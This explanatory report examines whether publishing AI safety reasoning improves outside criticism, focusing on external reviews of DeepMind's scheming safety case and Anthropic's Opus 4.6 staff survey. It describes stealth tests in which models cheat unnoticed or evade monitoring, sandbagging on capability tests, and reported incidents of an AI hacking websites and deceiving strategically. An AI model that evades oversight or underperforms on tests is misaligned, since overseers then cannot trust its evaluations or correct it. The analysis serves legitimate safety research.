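# Does publishing detailed safety reasoning improve the criticism AI developers receive?

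## What AI developers publish, and what counts as substantive criticism

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish a lot about how dangerous those models might be. They describe the tests they ran, the safeguards they added and sometimes their reasons for judging a model safe enough to release. Customers want some of this information, and laws such as California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act require some of it. Developers also publish so that outsiders can find their mistakes. An outsider who can follow the reasoning may notice a faulty test or a gap in an argument that the developer's staff missed.

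Publishing detailed safety reasoning does not obviously improve the criticism a developer receives. Someone has to read the document and raise a good objection, and the developer then has to hear the objection and act on it. Much of the evidence concerns a single company, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, which publishes a lot and which outsiders have reviewed often. This evidence may not apply to OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI.

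### The documents

A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, describing its abilities, safety tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 4.6 runs past 200 pages, mostly of results: scores on coding and science tests, rates of refusal when testers asked for something harmful, and findings from audits of the model's behaviour. The card also records that Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of its safety policy, chose to release the model under the company's third level of safeguards, but it gives less space to the reasons. To judge whether Opus 4.6 could do the job of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic relied mainly on staff impressions and an employee survey, because the model had roughly reached the benchmark scores at which the company could no longer use them to rule out the danger.

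A risk report is a periodic document in which a developer estimates the catastrophic risk from its models. Its main purpose is to give the reasons for that estimate. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) was the first under its current policy, which calls for a new one every three to six months. It covers the whole company, including models that only staff use, assesses safeguards together with the models' abilities, and rates each danger. Anthropic put the risk of sabotage by an AI model working inside an organisation at "very low but not negligible", and the risk of help with novel chemical or biological weapons at "low", with substantial uncertainty. It supported the sabotage rating with numbered claims, so a reader who doubts the rating can say which claim is wrong.

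A safety case argues step by step, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power wrote them long before AI developers did. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) place the burden of proof on the author, so readers assume that the system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. In their illustrative sketch, the author must show that the yearly chance of an event killing a thousand people or more is below one in ten million, and does so by arguing that the model lacks the ability to cause one. Google DeepMind has published a safety case of its own. A safety case differs from a risk report because its author has undertaken to reach a particular verdict and arranges reasons to support it. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) avoided the name "safety case" for their trial assessment,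 *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, because they were describing whatever risk existed and did not claim to have reduced it to a level fixed in advance.

Finally, a safety framework is a developer's standing policy on which abilities trigger which safeguards. By October 2024, according to Buhl and colleagues, four companies had published one (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a smaller firm, Magic) and sixteen had promised to. A framework shows, before any results are in, how a developer plans to act on them. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version effective 8 July), one threshold is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The policy is less binding than a set of promises. Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and states that it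 cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own.

### Two expectations about readers

The argument for publishing safety reasoning is that more people, with more varied backgrounds, can check it. The staff who write a risk report work in the same building and share many assumptions, while its readers may include a virologist, a statistician and a rival's engineer, each likely to notice something different. Buhl and colleagues expect an explicit argument to help both developers and third parties spot shortcomings in a risk assessment. Bowman and colleagues released their trial report "in the spirit of showing our work".

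But most people can be expected to react to the headline, because the documents are very long. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 has 186 pages, and the blog post *making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) spends most of its length working out just one of the report's three threat models. Few people will do that much work on a document they could read about in two minutes.

The news coverage of the August report gives the pessimists some support. Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) led with an unreleased internal model and a change in Anthropic's risk rating. Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, meaning AI systems that act on aims their makers would reject, from "very low" to "low". Most other outlets also led with the rating, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats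 with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), and so passed over a worse problem. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Claude from helping to build biological weapons had not run on the platforms where contractors test and rate its answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The Next Web gives no count of the coverage, and its own story shows that at least one newsroom read beyond the headline. The episode doesn't give the optimists much support either, because the journalist found a gap that Anthropic already knew about and had chosen to disclose. The February report is more telling. Anthropic published it while the filters were still off, and now admits that it had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk at all. An alert reader in February might have asked about the platforms,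 but nobody could have learned from the report that the filters were not running. Readers can test a published argument much more easily than they can supply a fact that the developer has missed.

### Four tests of a criticism

In this report, a good criticism is specific, checkable, new to the developer, and relevant to a conclusion or a decision.

Suppose a developer reports that its model Heron cannot help an amateur make a virus. Heron answered 82 of 200 virology questions correctly, or 41 per cent, which is below the danger threshold of 50 per cent that the developer had set. The developer concedes in the report that written questions do not measure laboratory skill.

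| Test | A criticism that passes | A criticism that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | "The 41 per cent comes from runs without web search, which Heron's customers will have." | "The biology section is unconvincing." |
| Can be checked | "The developer marked question 17 wrongly: the textbook it cites agrees with Heron." | "The people who wrote the biology section do not believe it themselves." |
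| New to the developer | "The marking software counted Heron's 40 refusals as wrong answers, which nobody at the company had noticed." | "Written questions do not measure skill in a laboratory." |
| Bears on a conclusion or decision | "Correct the 25 answers that the developer marked wrongly and Heron scores 53.5 per cent, above the danger line." | "One chart shows 42 per cent where the text gives 41." |

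Whether a reader can check a claim depends partly on what the developer publishes. Nobody can compare a test question with a textbook if the developer keeps the questions secret. Under Anthropic's policy, a report is "significantly redacted" if its public readers could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. Some outside work deals only with this problem. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian institute Simula, compares that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assesses how transparent and verifiable the documents are, not the models.

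Novelty is the hardest of the four for an outsider to judge. The critic who spots Heron's refusals cannot be sure that nobody at the company had noticed them. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that included a review of the report by one of its Claude models, which had access to internal messages. The Next Web reports that, according to the review, senior people had argued on both sides about whether to raise the misalignment rating. An outsider who attacked the new rating would therefore have repeated an argument already made inside the company, though the objection might still have helped the losing side.

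A criticism counts as substantive if it is specific and checkable, even if it turns out to be mistaken. Its value then depends on how new it is and how relevant it is to a decision. A performative reaction is praise or blame that signals a stance without engaging with the published argument, such as "another whitewash" or "finally, a responsible AI company".

A rude reaction can still be substantive criticism. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a claim-by-claim commentary on the August document, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) mocks Anthropic's suggestion that it would notice if its models were badly misbehaving because it monitors their logs. He replies that the company ran an evaluation in which an AI had unintended open access to the internet 141,006 times and on three occasions hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only when trouble at OpenAI prompted a search of old records. His criticism addresses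 a specific claim, gives a reason that others can check, and bears directly on the risk rating. Anthropic already knew the facts, so his contribution is the inference he draws from them. Elsewhere in the commentary, Mowshowitz calls the support for another claim "pretty weak" and adds little except that it rests on the company's experience, which is barely specific enough to pass the test. A fair count has to assess each criticism separately, because the same reader can make both good and bad ones.

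### Why the effect is hard to measure

An ideal experiment would compare what critics say when a document is published with what they would say if it were withheld, but researchers can observe only one of these outcomes for any document. They can't see the criticism that an unpublished risk report would have drawn, or the vaguer complaints that a published one may have replaced.

Researchers can compare releases with and without detailed reasoning, but the models differ as well as the documents, and a powerful model draws comment whatever its developer writes about it. The August report contained a great deal of new reasoning, but it also revealed the existence of what Mowshowitz thought was probably the best model in the world. Some of its readers would have read even a one-page announcement of that model.

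Developers also choose what to publish. Anthropic allows itself redactions for legal reasons, to protect trade secrets, for public safety and for privacy, but commits to disclosing that each redaction exists. Other companies may never write the sensitive passage at all. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the adoption of system cards and similar documents as uneven, and adds that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their models. Critics cannot challenge a company's reasoning about a scenario it never wrote down, so a developer that attracts many specific objections may have been more candid than one that attracts few. Even a candid developer chooses which evidence to present. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), argues that risk reports make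 Anthropic more transparent but still rely largely on self-reporting.

Some criticism happens in private. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section of the February report on AI systems that automate research. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* draws on a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of the report. METR tries to mark where its conclusions depend on this material, but readers cannot reconstruct the exchange from those marks.

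Private review also changes what the public can criticise. Bowman and his co-authors revised their 2025 trial report over several rounds with METR and an internal team whose job is to attack such arguments, and they substantially changed their account of the threats. The full report, Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), says that they made further edits in response to the reviews after finishing their main draft in August. Public readers never saw the errors those reviewers caught. A published document may therefore draw few objections because nobody read it closely or because somebody read it very closely before publication, and the public record usually won't show which.

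Publication might improve criticism in amount, in quality, or in how often the developer acts on it. Amount is the easiest to measure but the least informative, since a famous model can attract thousands of reactions that fail all four tests. Judging quality requires someone who has read both the document and the objection. Showing that a developer acted on a criticism requires a visible change and some reason to think that the criticism caused it.

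Better criticism does not always lead to action. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) recorded on its policy's web page that readers had noted two unclear passages. One was a threshold that could have meant either a doubling in the rate of AI progress or a doubling in researchers' productivity. The company promptly rewrote both passages and said that neither change significantly altered the policy. A Claude model's review of the August report contained a larger criticism, that one section was more reassuring than the full record supported. Anthropic agreed that the criticism was fair and said it would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time, but published the report anyway.

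The misalignment rating rose six months after the first report appeared. Anthropic attributed the rise to recent disclosures about how AI models had behaved in cybersecurity tests, and added that its own arguments probably still supported "very low". A tally of changes could easily mislead by counting this rise as a concession to critics.

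## What outside reviewers found in Google DeepMind's published safety case

In May 2025, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. They argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google was promoting as its most capable model, could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims that its developer would reject. They also published the tests on which the argument depends. Nearly a year later, a team of outsiders published a long review of the argument. The reviewers worked almost entirely from public documents, so their review shows what outsiders can find in a published argument. It also provides an example from a company other than Anthropic.

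### Claims, arguments and evidence

The reviewers used a format called claims, arguments and evidence, which engineers in older industries use to lay out safety cases. A claim is a true-or-false statement, such as "this pump will not overheat". Evidence is data, such as a test result or a maintenance record. An argument is the reasoning that links evidence to a claim, or smaller claims to a larger one. These form an upside-down tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the tips. Every argument also needs a side-warrant, which justifies that reasoning. If an engineer splits "the pump is safe" into "it will not overheat" and "it will not leak", the side-warrant has to justify leaving out other faults.

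A defeater is a specific doubt that, if correct, breaks a step in the argument. "The thermometer was faulty" challenges the evidence about overheating, while "the pump could also explode" challenges the split into two faults. Because each doubt attaches to one place in the tree, readers can trace its effect upwards and see whether the main claim still has enough support. The author can answer the doubt with more evidence, narrow the claim until the doubt no longer applies, or concede it and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. The reviewers applied Assurance 2.0, the demanding version of the format, which aims to leave no credible doubt that could change the conclusion.

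### DeepMind's argument

The top claim in DeepMind's diagram is that a given model, in a given deployment, "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". Two branches support this claim. The first is that, to cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need to match the most skilled humans at getting round oversight (stealth) and have at least a basic ability to work out and use facts about the setting in which it runs (situational awareness). The second is that Gemini lacks at least one of these abilities.

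Write H for "the model can cause severe harm", S for top human-level stealth and A for basic situational awareness. The argument then runs:

- If H, then both S and A.
- Either not S, or not A.
- Therefore not H.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts the premises has to accept the conclusion. By this reasoning, a model that lacks either ability is safe, so the tests only have to show that one is missing.

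DeepMind considered three ways a model working inside the company might do severe harm: by sabotaging code, research or people's decisions. To argue that the model would need stealth, DeepMind compared it with an employee. It reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled humans from sabotaging or taking over the company, so a model under comparable oversight would have to be as stealthy as those humans. It appealed to expert consensus to argue that the model would also need situational awareness.

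The second branch rests on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which reuses most of them on a later model, gives examples. In one stealth test, the model works in customer support and has to resolve as many tickets as possible while following certain rules. Breaking the rules is faster, but a separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them, so to get the top score the model has to work out when it can cheat unnoticed. In one awareness test, the task requires more text than the model's settings let it produce at a time, so the model can succeed only by noticing the restriction and editing its own settings.

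These tasks are proxies, so for each ability DeepMind also had to claim that the tasks reflect what a scheming model would have to do in practice and that Gemini did badly on them. For stealth, doing badly meant doing worse than human participants.

### What six reviewers found in four person-months

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) describes a review by six people who each worked on it about one day a week for three months. Together they knew system safety, AI governance, machine learning and AI testing, though some were working on a safety case for the first time. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the intent of its main claim before they started and was able to comment on a draft near the end. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, by contrast, drew on nonpublic material.

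Each reviewer first read the paper alone and wrote down doubts, so that no one's first impression would influence the others. The team then checked the scope of the safety case, tested its logic step by step, looked for counterexamples, weighed the test results and wrote three "counter-cases" against its main supports. The reviewers tried to show that the system was unsafe, to offset the bias of authors who had tried to show that it was safe.

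Between them, the reviewers found many of the problems on their first reading, and the more experienced members found more of them. They spent the later weeks mostly turning these doubts into specific objections, identifying where each problem occurred and explaining why it was a problem. They left out a few good points in the process. One reviewer had noted that a model doesn't need stealth where nobody is monitoring it effectively, and the team regretted not developing the point.

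The review lists 20 defeaters and marks ten as doubts that DeepMind had already raised about its own case. At least one of the other ten is not really new either. The reviewers object that the pass mark for the awareness tests may be arbitrary, but elsewhere they quote DeepMind calling its thresholds "somewhat arbitrary". The review still adds about nine doubts to those DeepMind published, which is a respectable number, though DeepMind's staff may have thought of some of them and left them out.

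Several findings concern what the main claim means. DeepMind's paper never defines "severe harm". In another paper, the company described it as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left society to decide the exact threshold. The reviewers could not use this description, so they took figures from a New York law and a British government scale: a single incident causing losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

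The description of the deployment is just as vague. DeepMind wrote of "internal deployment", which could mean use by its own researchers or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain Android, Search and Gmail. DeepMind also didn't specify which tools the model would have or who would check its work. This omission seriously weakens the argument, because how much stealth the model would need depends on how closely people watch it.

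The diagram and the text also don't match. The text mostly discusses harm through scheming, and the abstract calls the models "almost certainly incapable" of it, but the diagram's main claim covers severe harm of any kind and omits "almost". The reviewers came to understand that DeepMind had intended the broader claim, on the assumption that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming, though the mismatch looks like careless drafting. They probably learned this from DeepMind, which they had asked about this claim before starting their review, because they were unlikely to have worked it out by rereading the paper.

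The most important finding was that DeepMind gave little support for its comparison of AI models with employees. Its diagram includes the premise "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm" and labels the supporting evidence "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers looked for this evidence and found one short paragraph of assertion, which they called an intuitive analogy. The analogy works only if oversight of humans has a good record, AI models receive oversight at least as close, and models resemble humans in the ways that matter. DeepMind had itself listed reasons to doubt the last two conditions. A model may act faster than its overseers can follow, have more opportunities to do harm than any employee, or produce more code than people can review.

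The reviewers also found the appeal to expert consensus weak. DeepMind cited two works to show that severe harm requires situational awareness. The reviewers agreed that both works treat awareness as important for deliberate scheming, but said that neither establishes that a "basic" level is the right minimum, and that one describes failures that require no awareness.

The diagram helped the critics here. DeepMind had drawn the premise as a box and labelled its evidence, so anyone could compare the label with what the paper contained. In ordinary prose, readers can mistake a paragraph of analogy for background.

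### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

Barrett and colleagues also tried to refute the premise with two historical examples. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code, sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. In each case, one change got through ordinary controls and reached a system where it could do enormous damage, without anyone at the company needing exceptional stealth.

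Knight Capital's loss is too small to count, at less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. CrowdStrike probably does count, though the figure is less certain than the review suggests. The reviewers put the losses at $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone, but the headline of the article they cite gives an upper limit, "up to £2.3bn". Losses in other countries would add to the total.

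Both incidents were accidents, and how strong the objection is depends on which version of DeepMind's claim it targets. The CrowdStrike incident is enough to refute the broad version, because people under default oversight did cause severe harm, which makes the premise in the diagram false as written. A misaligned model could also break something important by mistake, without a plan or any awareness of its situation.

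The incident is weaker evidence against the narrower claim about scheming, because DeepMind's text concerns deliberate sabotage and CrowdStrike's faulty update was an accident. It is still relevant because a saboteur can imitate an honest mistake. If CrowdStrike's checks let through a harmful update that nobody had disguised, they would presumably have let through the same update from someone who intended the harm. The saboteur would need to know which mistake to make, but not how to hide it especially well, and discovery a day later would not undo the damage. The incident doesn't show how often this would work. A company may stop hundreds of bad changes for each one it misses, and a saboteur who needed many attempts would run a high risk of being caught. But it does show that sabotage needing little stealth was possible at one company, so DeepMind needs to explain why Google's controls would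 prevent it.

The review's appendix contains a better example, in which the harm was severe and the concealment deliberate. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost about €4.9 billion after a trader hid unauthorised positions from its controls. The reviewers mention the case only in passing and group it with the two accidents. DeepMind could reply that its argument already allows for exceptionally skilled humans, and that the trader was one of them. That would be hard to disprove because DeepMind's paper never precisely defines "top human-level stealth". The premise needs a tighter definition so that DeepMind can't dismiss every counterexample in this way.

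The reviewers also outlined how Google's internal use of the model could lead to severe harm. In some scenarios, a misaligned model acts against the company or weakens the safeguards meant to contain its successor. In others, the model has no hidden aims, but staff rely on it too heavily or give it more access than its task requires. The second group is relevant only to the broad claim. The reviewers used their judgement to rate how plausible each scenario is, without incident data.

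Even if the attack on the stealth premise succeeds completely, DeepMind's argument about scheming would still have some support, because a model that needs situational awareness to scheme, and lacks it, cannot scheme. The argument would then depend entirely on the eleven awareness tests.

### How much the tests prove

In nine of those eleven tests, the model has to realise the same thing, that it cannot finish a task unless it changes a configuration file. The reviewers therefore count about three distinct tests in the suite. DeepMind had already conceded that the tests might be too specific, but the reviewers showed how specific they are. Anyone can check the count because DeepMind released the tests, whereas outsiders often cannot rerun the tests behind a system card. Of the review's objections, this one best meets the standards of being specific, checkable and relevant.

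The reviewers judged each result by how much more likely it would be if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. For a claim C and evidence E, this is the ratio P(E|C) / P(E|not C). A ratio far above 1 means the evidence strongly supports the claim, and a ratio near 1 means it gives little support. Gemini's failures on the awareness tests are what one would expect from a model without situational awareness, but also from a model that had it and handled tools badly or gave up too soon, which lowers the ratio.

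The reviewers published verbal grades instead of numbers because the probabilities would have been subjective and the tests overlap. For both abilities, they found moderate support for the claim that Gemini does not reliably show the ability on DeepMind's tasks, and weak support for the claim that it lacks the ability in real use. They gave much weight to only two of the five stealth tests, one on covering tracks and one on evading a monitoring system. They counted two others slightly against DeepMind. In one of these, models swayed people's decisions without detection between 35 and 56 per cent of the time. The two reviewers who did this exercise found it useful for their own thinking but got little of direct use from it.

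Their broadest objection is that no amount of testing from the outside would be enough. Systems that can cause severe harm must usually be shown to have a chance of failure of around one in a billion, and engineers know of no way to show this by testing alone. If a model fails a test in all of n independent attempts, we can say with 95 per cent confidence only that its success rate is below about 3/n. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 3 Pro 50 attempts at each test, so failing all of them would put the limit at about 6 per cent. Lowering the limit to one in a billion would take about three billion failed attempts.

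The objection about a billion trials is unfair to DeepMind in one respect, because the company was trying to show that an ability is missing, not to estimate how often a working machine breaks down. Fifty wrong answers are enough to conclude that a pupil probably cannot do long division, provided the pupil is trying. But a model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which is known as sandbagging. According to the review, DeepMind acknowledged this possibility but took no measures against it and offered no argument for ruling it out. A model that sandbagged would already have some of the awareness that the tests are meant to detect, so the safety case partly assumes what it is meant to prove. This objection is more serious than the one about a billion trials, and every developer that infers safety from poor test scores has to answer it.

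### The standards of older industries

Much of what the reviewers found missing is material that safety engineers routinely expect, such as a hazard log, a target for each risk and a record of who accepted the remaining risk. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain where these expectations come from and argue that AI safety cases take their name from an older practice but lack most of its substance.

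Safety cases began formally in the British nuclear industry in 1965. In that older practice, engineers develop the safety case alongside the system, from early design until the owners take the system out of service. They first identify what could go wrong, then remove the hazards they can, reduce the others and record what is left. The written argument reports on this work. AI researchers have mostly written about safety cases as documents for release, when the model already exists and the question is whether tests reveal anything dangerous. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aviation, where an engine is safe to use because of decisions engineers made while designing it, and test results are only part of the argument. A similar decision for an AI model might be to change its training so that it learns less about weapons.

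Feakins and colleagues also criticise a published template for AI safety cases in which a claim rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. Barrett and colleagues found the same fault in DeepMind's diagram. This is weaker corroboration than it seems, because Feakins and colleagues do not discuss DeepMind's case and both groups draw on the same engineering tradition. Robin Bloomfield, a co-author of the review of DeepMind's case, also helped devise Assurance 2.0, the method the review used to find fault with it.

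A safety case can also depart from the format without the model being dangerous. Buhl and colleagues, who favour safety cases for AI, concede that there is little empirical evidence that they work even in older industries. Feakins and colleagues accept that many of the quantitative methods may not suit systems as unpredictable as large AI models. Reviewers therefore need to explain why each departure matters, and in some cases they do. For example, the format's guidance discourages "either-or" arguments like DeepMind's second branch. The reviewers point out that a model with little situational awareness could still do harm if its instructions happened to contain the facts it needed, and that a model with little stealth could persuade staff to relax their oversight. If either ability is sometimes enough, DeepMind has to show that Gemini lacks both.

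### What the reviewers could not judge

The reviewers never learned whether the safety case had influenced any decision. Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card cites it, and DeepMind's policy requires an assessment before outside release, which suggests that the case mattered. But the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory and gives no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. The timing is also inconclusive. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had launched the model in late March without a safety report, so DeepMind published its argument weeks after the release, but it may have run the tests and discussed the results much earlier.

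Much of the review depends on the paper's purpose. Barrett and colleagues judged it by the standards for a safety case that supports a deployment decision. If DeepMind meant it as research, the absence of a hazard log is not a fault, but the gap in the analogy with employees and the narrowness of the awareness tests still are.

A later document, which the reviewers do not cite, partly answers this question. In November 2025 Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro had solved three of the eleven situational awareness challenges and one of the four stealth challenges, and repeated that no explicit acceptance criteria applied. It also reported that outside testers had found a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances, but replied that this was very unlikely to cause severe harm in the real world because the model lacked sufficient stealth and situational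 awareness. DeepMind was therefore using its May 2025 argument as a reason to worry less about a troubling result.

Other questions could not be answered without access to DeepMind. The reviewers could not tell whether it had done a hazard analysis without publishing it, or whether anyone had weighed and accepted the risk that remained after it left ten of its own doubts unresolved. They also knew nothing about how Google staff oversee the model in practice, which the stealth premise depends on. To make progress, they built substitutes for the missing information, including an eleven-part model of the system and their own estimate of how rigorous the case needed to be. They write that with closer contact they might have rejected the case quickly and asked for the missing material first. Part of the four person-months therefore went on reconstructing information that DeepMind could have given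 them.

DeepMind does not appear to have published a reply, and the review does not record whether the company commented on the draft. On 17 April 2026, ten days before the review's date, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) introduced a formal "tracked" level for stealth and situational awareness. A model that reaches this level must now meet stated conditions before outside release or high-risk internal use. This partly ties the tests to decisions, which the reviewers had wanted. DeepMind may have seen their draft by then, but there is no evidence that it prompted the change.

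The reviewers worried that publishing criticism of a safety case could discourage developers from sharing such cases in future. DeepMind's unusual openness about its reasoning and doubts allowed them to list 20 defeaters, while a company that published only test scores would have given them much less to criticize. They tried to soften their criticism by thanking DeepMind, praising the clarity of the argument and describing the gaps as typical of the whole field. They also recommended that the company, rather than named employees, sign any safety case that supports a release, partly because people find criticism uncomfortable and partly because the company takes responsibility for the release.

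## How readers and auditors criticised the staff survey behind Claude Opus 4.6

Almost everything Barrett and colleagues knew about DeepMind's argument was public, but one critic of Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do a junior researcher's job also saw nonpublic material. Readers criticised the claim within days, using only what Anthropic had published (a text-only review). METR criticised it three months later, after also seeing the questionnaire and other nonpublic material (an access review). Both reviews examined the same survey of 16 people, so their objections can be compared one by one.

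### The question and the answers

Anthropic's policy in February 2026 set a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. If a model crossed it, the company had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk that the model might pursue its own aims. The tests that might have shown Opus 4.6 to be below the threshold had largely become too easy for it. It scored 0.6124 on one set of research tasks, where a score below 0.6 would have shown that it was below the threshold. On another task it made a piece of code run 427 times faster, and Anthropic had estimated that a 300-fold speedup would take a human expert about 40 hours. The model achieved this with an experimental scaffold, which is software built around a model to help it carry out a task. Its best result with the standard scaffold was a 190-fold speedup.

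Anthropic therefore surveyed 16 members of its technical staff, according to its system card. It asked them whether the model was more than 50 per cent likely to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher after three months of improvements to its scaffolding and tools. Earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users of Claude, but this time Anthropic deliberately included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance jobs.

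Eleven people said that such a replacement was unlikely. Three said it was likely with the improvements, and two said it was already possible.

Anthropic then contacted the last five directly. Several had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with a yes, such as that the model was unlikely to handle week-long tasks even with human help, or that it had made them only slightly more productive. Anthropic wrote that all five had either been forecasting an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It reported the final result as 0 of 16.

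Anthropic acknowledged that this evidence was not strong. It described the case as "more tenuous than for any previous model" and put Opus 4.6 in a "gray zone". On 10 February, it added on its policy page that ruling out the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". For that reason it also published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, which is roughly what the policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. A critic who said only that a staff survey is a weak basis for such a decision was therefore repeating a point Anthropic had already made.

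### What readers objected to within days

Zvi Mowshowitz made the most detailed early criticism of the survey in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), the second part of a long commentary on the system card. He objected mainly to the 50 per cent cut-off, which he called "the wrong question". He argued that Anthropic needed to rule out the possibility that the model could replace a junior researcher, and that a person who thinks this unlikely has not ruled it out. In his view, even a 10 per cent chance meant that Anthropic should treat the model as over the threshold.

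The arithmetic supports him. If all 16 respondents put the chance at 40 per cent, none of them is above 50 per cent, so the published result is 0 of 16. The result is the same if they all put the chance at one in a thousand. Their average estimate could therefore lie anywhere from 0 to 50 per cent.

The first set of answers is more informative. Five people were above 50 per cent and eleven were not. The average is lowest if the five were only just above 50 per cent and the other eleven were at zero:

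(5 × 0.5 + 11 × 0) / 16 ≈ 0.16

It is highest if the five were certain and the eleven were at almost 50 per cent:

(5 × 1 + 11 × 0.5) / 16 ≈ 0.66

If the staff's first answers are taken at face value, their average estimate was at least 16 per cent, which is above Mowshowitz's line. Anthropic would answer that the five had misunderstood the question or changed their minds. That may be right, but it makes the follow-up conversations very important, because they are the only reason the result looks clean rather than worrying.

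The 10 per cent figure is Mowshowitz's own, and Anthropic's system card does not give a probability at which the company would have to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. But the right figure must be well below 50 per cent if "rule out" is to keep its ordinary meaning, since an engineer who thinks a bridge has a 40 per cent chance of collapsing has not ruled out a collapse.

He also doubted that many people would recognise that the first model to cross the threshold had done so. Such a model would presumably be good at some parts of the job and poor at others, and cautious staff would say "probably not yet". A survey that required confident yeses would therefore detect the crossing late.

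He asked how many yes answers would have changed Anthropic's decision. The system card gives a partial answer. Anthropic expected a model over the threshold to receive "many affirmative responses" from staff across most or all of the company's internal domains. Five out of 16 might not have been enough, in which case the follow-ups changed the headline number but not the decision. Nobody can be sure, because Anthropic had not set a required number in advance.

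Mowshowitz wondered whether the follow-ups had reminded five employees how important it was not to say yes, though he had no evidence of what anyone had said. The follow-ups have a flaw even if nobody felt pressured. Anthropic describes checking only the people who had said yes, which could lower the number of yeses but not raise it. Some of the other eleven may also have misread the question or might have become more optimistic on reflection, but their answers stood.

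Mowshowitz also quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who wanted to know more about the experimental scaffold, software that could more than double the model's performance. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic might have good reason to keep the scaffold private, but hoped that everyone who answered the survey had known about it. This is one of his better points, because the survey asked people to predict what three months of better scaffolding would achieve, and Anthropic already had a scaffold that had greatly improved one result. A respondent who did not know about it would probably have guessed too low. The system card does not report which respondents knew about the scaffold.

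The other reactions he quotes are less useful. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI, called the reliance on the survey "crazy". He added that Anthropic's original commitments would probably have required it to halt development for a time. Readers could check this against the 2023 policy, but in the quoted remark Barnett does not say which passage he means. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, called the situation "objectively nuts" and said that Anthropic and its competitors were under almost no pressure to behave differently. Anthropic could not address his complaint by improving the survey, because it concerns the incentives of the whole industry.

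Mowshowitz still thought Anthropic was right to release Opus 4.6 under its third level of safeguards. He found many of the automated tests meaningful, and he thought they suggested the model was close to the threshold but not over it. He objected to a method that he expected to fail on a stronger model.

### METR's nine issues

METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which came out about two weeks after the system card and used the survey again to support a larger claim. In the report's section on automated research, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research and development in any key field, and that the risk of a catastrophe from such automation was therefore "very low". The survey is relevant because a model that cannot replace Anthropic's most junior researcher cannot replace all of its researchers.

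METR officially began work on its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) on 6 March, when Anthropic gave a small METR team a nonpublic supplement to the report. The supplement included the survey questions, details of the follow-ups, an internal review and some results from monitoring the pace of AI research at Anthropic. METR and Anthropic discussed the material in a shared Slack channel. METR sent Anthropic a list of its disagreements on 25 March and a draft review on 14 April.

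On 27 April METR delivered two versions of its review, as it had for the sabotage report it reviewed in March (METR, 2026). The original assessed the risk report as it then stood, while the updated version assumed that Anthropic would make certain corrections in response. METR published both on 8 May and recommended that readers use the original.

METR graded each issue by its effect on the report's conclusion. A minor issue was very unlikely to change the conclusion. A significant issue introduced meaningful uncertainty about a claim but did not change the conclusion, and a critical issue would probably have affected it. In its original review, METR listed five significant issues, four minor ones and no critical ones.

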